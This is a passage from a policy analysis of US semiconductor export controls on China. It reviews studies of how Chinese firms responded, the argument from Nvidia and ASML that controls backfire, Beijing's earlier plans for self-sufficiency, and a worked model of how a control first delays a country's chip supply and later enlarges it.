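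The importers of controlled products cut their purchases of those products from the United States by about 90 per cent relative to the other group. Their purchases from all countries fell by 55 per cent, so other countries replaced only part of the American supply. These importers also raised their research spending by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent. The increases lasted at least six years. The two groups had similar patenting trends before 2007.

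The result for Chinese companies that made the controlled products is more relevant to foreign availability. Their patent applications on those technologies rose by 361 per cent. The percentage is large because these companies had hardly any such patents to begin with. The increase amounts to 0.07 applications per company a year, or one extra application a year for every 14 companies. Liu and colleagues had to identify these companies from tax invoices for 2014, seven years after the control began, so some may have entered the business because of the control.

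The comparison has another weakness. Officials chose which products to drop partly by whether China could get them from other countries. The products they kept under control were therefore probably harder to replace, which gave importers more reason to do their own research. The result may not apply to products with other foreign suppliers, such as an etching tool that Tokyo Electron also sells. China had also launched a large national technology plan in 2006, and if its money went mainly to the controlled technologies, the study's estimate of the control's effect would include some of the plan's effects.

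When Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely by size, growth and earlier research, the increase in patents was statistically significant, but the increase in research spending no longer was. The importers' sales also fell by 3.4 per cent and their capital by 5.7 per cent.

Other researchers who have studied companies on the Entity List disagree about the effect on innovation, but the damage to the listed companies seems clear. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) estimated that listing reduced a Chinese company's revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and assets by 36 per cent, but generally did not put it out of business. They work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

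*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, compared 182 listed companies with similar unlisted ones. The listed companies produced fewer and less influential patents, and the whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026) found no increase in listed companies' research spending, though those under the strictest restrictions received more money from the Chinese government. But Albertson and colleagues cite four recent papers in which listing led to more research or patenting.

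The studies agree more about the effects one step up the supply chain. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in fields that supply technology to the restricted ones. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, report that upstream companies became more productive and did more original research, while the listed companies and their customers did worse. A control on a chipmaker could thus hurt the chipmaker but help the Chinese companies that make its tools, which are the companies an assessor would examine for foreign availability.

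Export controls can create demand for substitutes well beyond the sales they forbid. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, found that once a Chinese customer became subject to controls, its American suppliers often dropped unrestricted Chinese customers too, apparently fearing that they would pass goods on to restricted ones. The restricted companies formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers and bought more from their existing non-American suppliers.

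Much of that demand goes to other foreign companies. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission, found that unilateral American controls increased exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore. American toolmakers have factories in Singapore, so some of the increase there could be their own sales. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) modeled a complete break in the chip trade with China and estimated that American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, while Chinese companies would gain only $9 billion. A one-year estimate gives little idea of how much the Chinese companies would grow later.

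### The case made by Nvidia and ASML

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has repeatedly argued that export controls spur China to develop substitutes. In May 2025 he called the controls "a failure" (Axios, 2025). He said they gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster (Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a ‘failure’*, 2025). A year later he said the policy "has already largely backfired" (Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*). In December 2026 he again warned that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026).

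The argument is strongest for software. A Chinese AI company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's. When DeepSeek could not finish training its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it went back to Nvidia. Each time a company makes that choice, Huawei loses a sale, along with the fault reports and experienced programmers that would have improved its software. If DeepSeek had not been able to return to Nvidia, its engineers would have had to keep working on the problem, and their solutions would have helped Huawei's next customer.

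An American control on Nvidia's chips pushes thousands of good programmers to use Huawei's inferior system, at no cost to Beijing. Chinese subsidies can pay for a chip factory, but they cannot easily make programmers switch. The effect would also outlast the control, because programs written for Huawei's chips would keep working after Nvidia returned. Huawei could then offer its chips and the improved software in other countries, where Nvidia now has most of the market.

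ASML makes a similar argument about machines. According to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), the company has repeatedly called the MATCH Act a terrible idea and predicted that a blockade would speed up Chinese toolmaking. Chinese toolmakers have had little practice in real factories because chipmakers preferred ASML's machines, and the bill would take away that choice. It would also ban servicing, which would leave Chinese engineers to repair hundreds of ASML machines and learn from them.

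Both companies would earn more under looser rules, which is a reason to check the argument but doesn't make it wrong. Some of the timing fits the argument. The share of Chinese tools in Chinese factories' equipment purchases rose mostly after the October 2022 controls, and Huawei's sales of AI chips also grew quickly in those years. But Beijing was pressing companies to buy domestic products throughout this period, so the controls can't account for all of the growth.

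### China's plans before the controls

The Chinese government wanted its own chip industry long before the United States restricted Huawei or SMIC. CSIS traces the policy to a 2006 plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. A September 2015 roadmap set targets for chipmaking tools. By 2020 Chinese companies were to supply half of the equipment for chips between 90 and 32 nanometres, and half of the lithography machines for 90-nanometre chips. By 2025 they were to supply 30 per cent of the equipment for chips of 20 to 14 nanometres and make immersion lithography machines. They were to make EUV machines before 2030.

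The first Chinese immersion machines reportedly went into production in 2026, after the deadline that officials had set before the controls. This is evidence against the claim that the controls greatly accelerated Chinese lithography, but it is not conclusive. Government targets are often too optimistic, and the machines might have arrived even later without the controls.

State funding for Chinese toolmakers also came before the broad controls of 2022. China's national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, invested in AMEC in 2015. CSIS adds that Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Naura is a less convincing example because Washington had already restricted Huawei and SMIC by then, and Beijing may have been responding to those restrictions.

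Research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly from 2015, but its growth slowed somewhat after 2021. If the controls had caused the boom, growth would more likely have sped up after 2021. CSIS suggests that the earlier controls made Chinese companies want local tools more but still let the toolmakers buy American parts and advice, while the controls of 2022 and 2023 cut off much of that help. It also concedes that heavy stockpiling of foreign tools could explain the slowdown. The figures leave out SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking companies, where the controls may have had the most effect.

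Chinese industries have also caught up in fields without export controls. The United States did not restrict equipment for making silicon solar cells, and China now dominates the production of both the cells and the equipment. Tesla opened a factory in Shanghai and bought parts from Chinese suppliers, who improved and now also supply its Chinese competitors. Foreign toolmakers trained Chinese chipmakers to use their machines, and industry sources told CSIS that the toolmakers had sometimes helped develop advanced processes. Selling to China can therefore strengthen Chinese competitors as well as weaken them.

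Etching is the example closest to the legal test. BIS made its positive finding on Chinese etchers before the restrictions on Huawei, SMIC or advanced chip factories, when American companies could still apply for licences to sell their own etchers. An older control already applied to etchers, so this is an imperfect example of a substitute developing without controls, but it shows that a Chinese substitute could appear under a fairly mild policy.

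The case of the memory company YMTC offers evidence for both sides. In 2019, when no significant American control applied to it, YMTC began a campaign to remove American products from its supply chain. More than 800 people from YMTC and its suppliers worked on the campaign full-time. YMTC was worried because ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, had lost access to American chips in April 2018. A control on one company can thus lead another to look for substitutes, just as American encryption companies lost business in the 1990s because of uncertainty about licences.

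Yet YMTC kept buying many American tools until the United States restricted it in 2022. The search for substitutes began out of fear of losing these tools, but actually losing them seems to have made YMTC rely on the substitutes.

CSIS concludes that no American concession would now persuade Beijing to give up its goal. It argues that if the United States sold China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep building its own. The comparison captures the government's motives well, but those of private companies less well. A navy will accept a worse submarine for the sake of independence more readily than DeepSeek will accept a worse chip, and Huang's argument is mainly about customers like DeepSeek.

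### Delay as the purpose

Even if the controls speed up Chinese substitutes, they may have achieved what officials wanted. The National Research Council's committee had described delay as one purpose of the encryption controls. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, according to CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*. Earlier policy had let China buy better equipment over time, as long as China stayed some years behind.

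If export controls are meant to secure a lead during a few important years, a good Chinese chip in 2032 would not show that they had failed. Someone who expects AI to advance very quickly has a strong reason to value computing power now over computing power in ten years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, an AI developer that competes with Chinese developers, opposes selling China powerful chips or the tools to make them.

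How long such a lead lasts is uncertain. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) accepts that controls make computing power harder and more expensive to get in the short term, but finds little evidence, historical or current, that the resulting performance gap lasts long. Smuggling also shortens the lead. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. That would be about 750,000 chips if each drew roughly 2 kilowatts, as in a Blackwell rack, but the real number depends on the mix of models.

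A policy of delay is hard to judge unless officials say how long the delay should last. Otherwise, they could count any Chinese shortage as success and any Chinese product as something they had expected anyway.

### A control that delays supply and then enlarges it

Suppose that without an export control, Country X would import 80,000 AI chips a year and make 20,000. The control cuts the total to 50,000 a year for five years. During that time X's customers switch to domestic chips, and from the sixth year X makes 120,000 a year itself. All the chips are equally good.

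Under the control, X gets 250,000 fewer chips in the first five years and 20,000 more in each later year. The extra chips make up for the shortfall after another twelve and a half years, in the middle of year 18. An assessor who applied the foreign availability test in year 6 would find enough domestic chips and lift the control, but lifting it would not undo the growth of X's industry.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

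| Assumption | Chips withheld during the delay | Extra chips a year afterwards | Years of extra supply needed to cancel the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 250,000 | 20,000 | 12.5 |
| X catches up after two years | 100,000 | 20,000 | 5 |
| Smugglers bring in 20,000 a year during the delay | 150,000 | 20,000 | 7.5 |
| X would have had 110,000 a year from year 6 anyway | 250,000 | 10,000 | 25 |
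| X would have had 120,000 a year from year 6 anyway | 250,000 | 0 | Never |

The last two rows show why it matters that Beijing's plans came before the controls. If X was going to build the industry anyway, the control only delays its supply. Huang's argument depends on a large difference between what X makes after the control and what it would have made without it. The studies of Chinese companies suggest such a difference exists, but they measure it in patents and revenue, and nobody has reliably converted those into chips or machines.

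How much X values getting chips sooner matters as much. If each year's delay makes a chip worth 10 per cent less to X, the withheld chips are worth about as much as 205,000 chips received in the first year. The extra chips are worth only about 118,000 on the same basis, even if X keeps making them for ever, so the control is worthwhile on this measure. At 5 per cent a year, the extra chips offset the delay after about 26 years.

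These sums treat every chip as equally secure, but imported chips can be cut off. If war broke out in year 10 and the United States and its allies stopped all sales to X, the early control would leave X better supplied. Had they never imposed it, X would lose its 80,000 imported chips a year and have 20,000 left. After the early control, X would have 120,000, all made at home, and the United States would have no sales left to stop when stopping them mattered most. This is probably the most serious drawback of a control that creates substitutes, though it is smaller if X would have replaced most of its imports by year 10 anyway.

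Export controls also harm the exporting country. Crosignani and colleagues estimated that American suppliers lost $130 billion in market value when their Chinese customers came under controls. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau study of the 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia, found that affected American companies also exported less of other products and less to other countries. In the model in *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, a government that cares only about consumption has no reason to impose such controls, so the case for them depends on how much a government values security.
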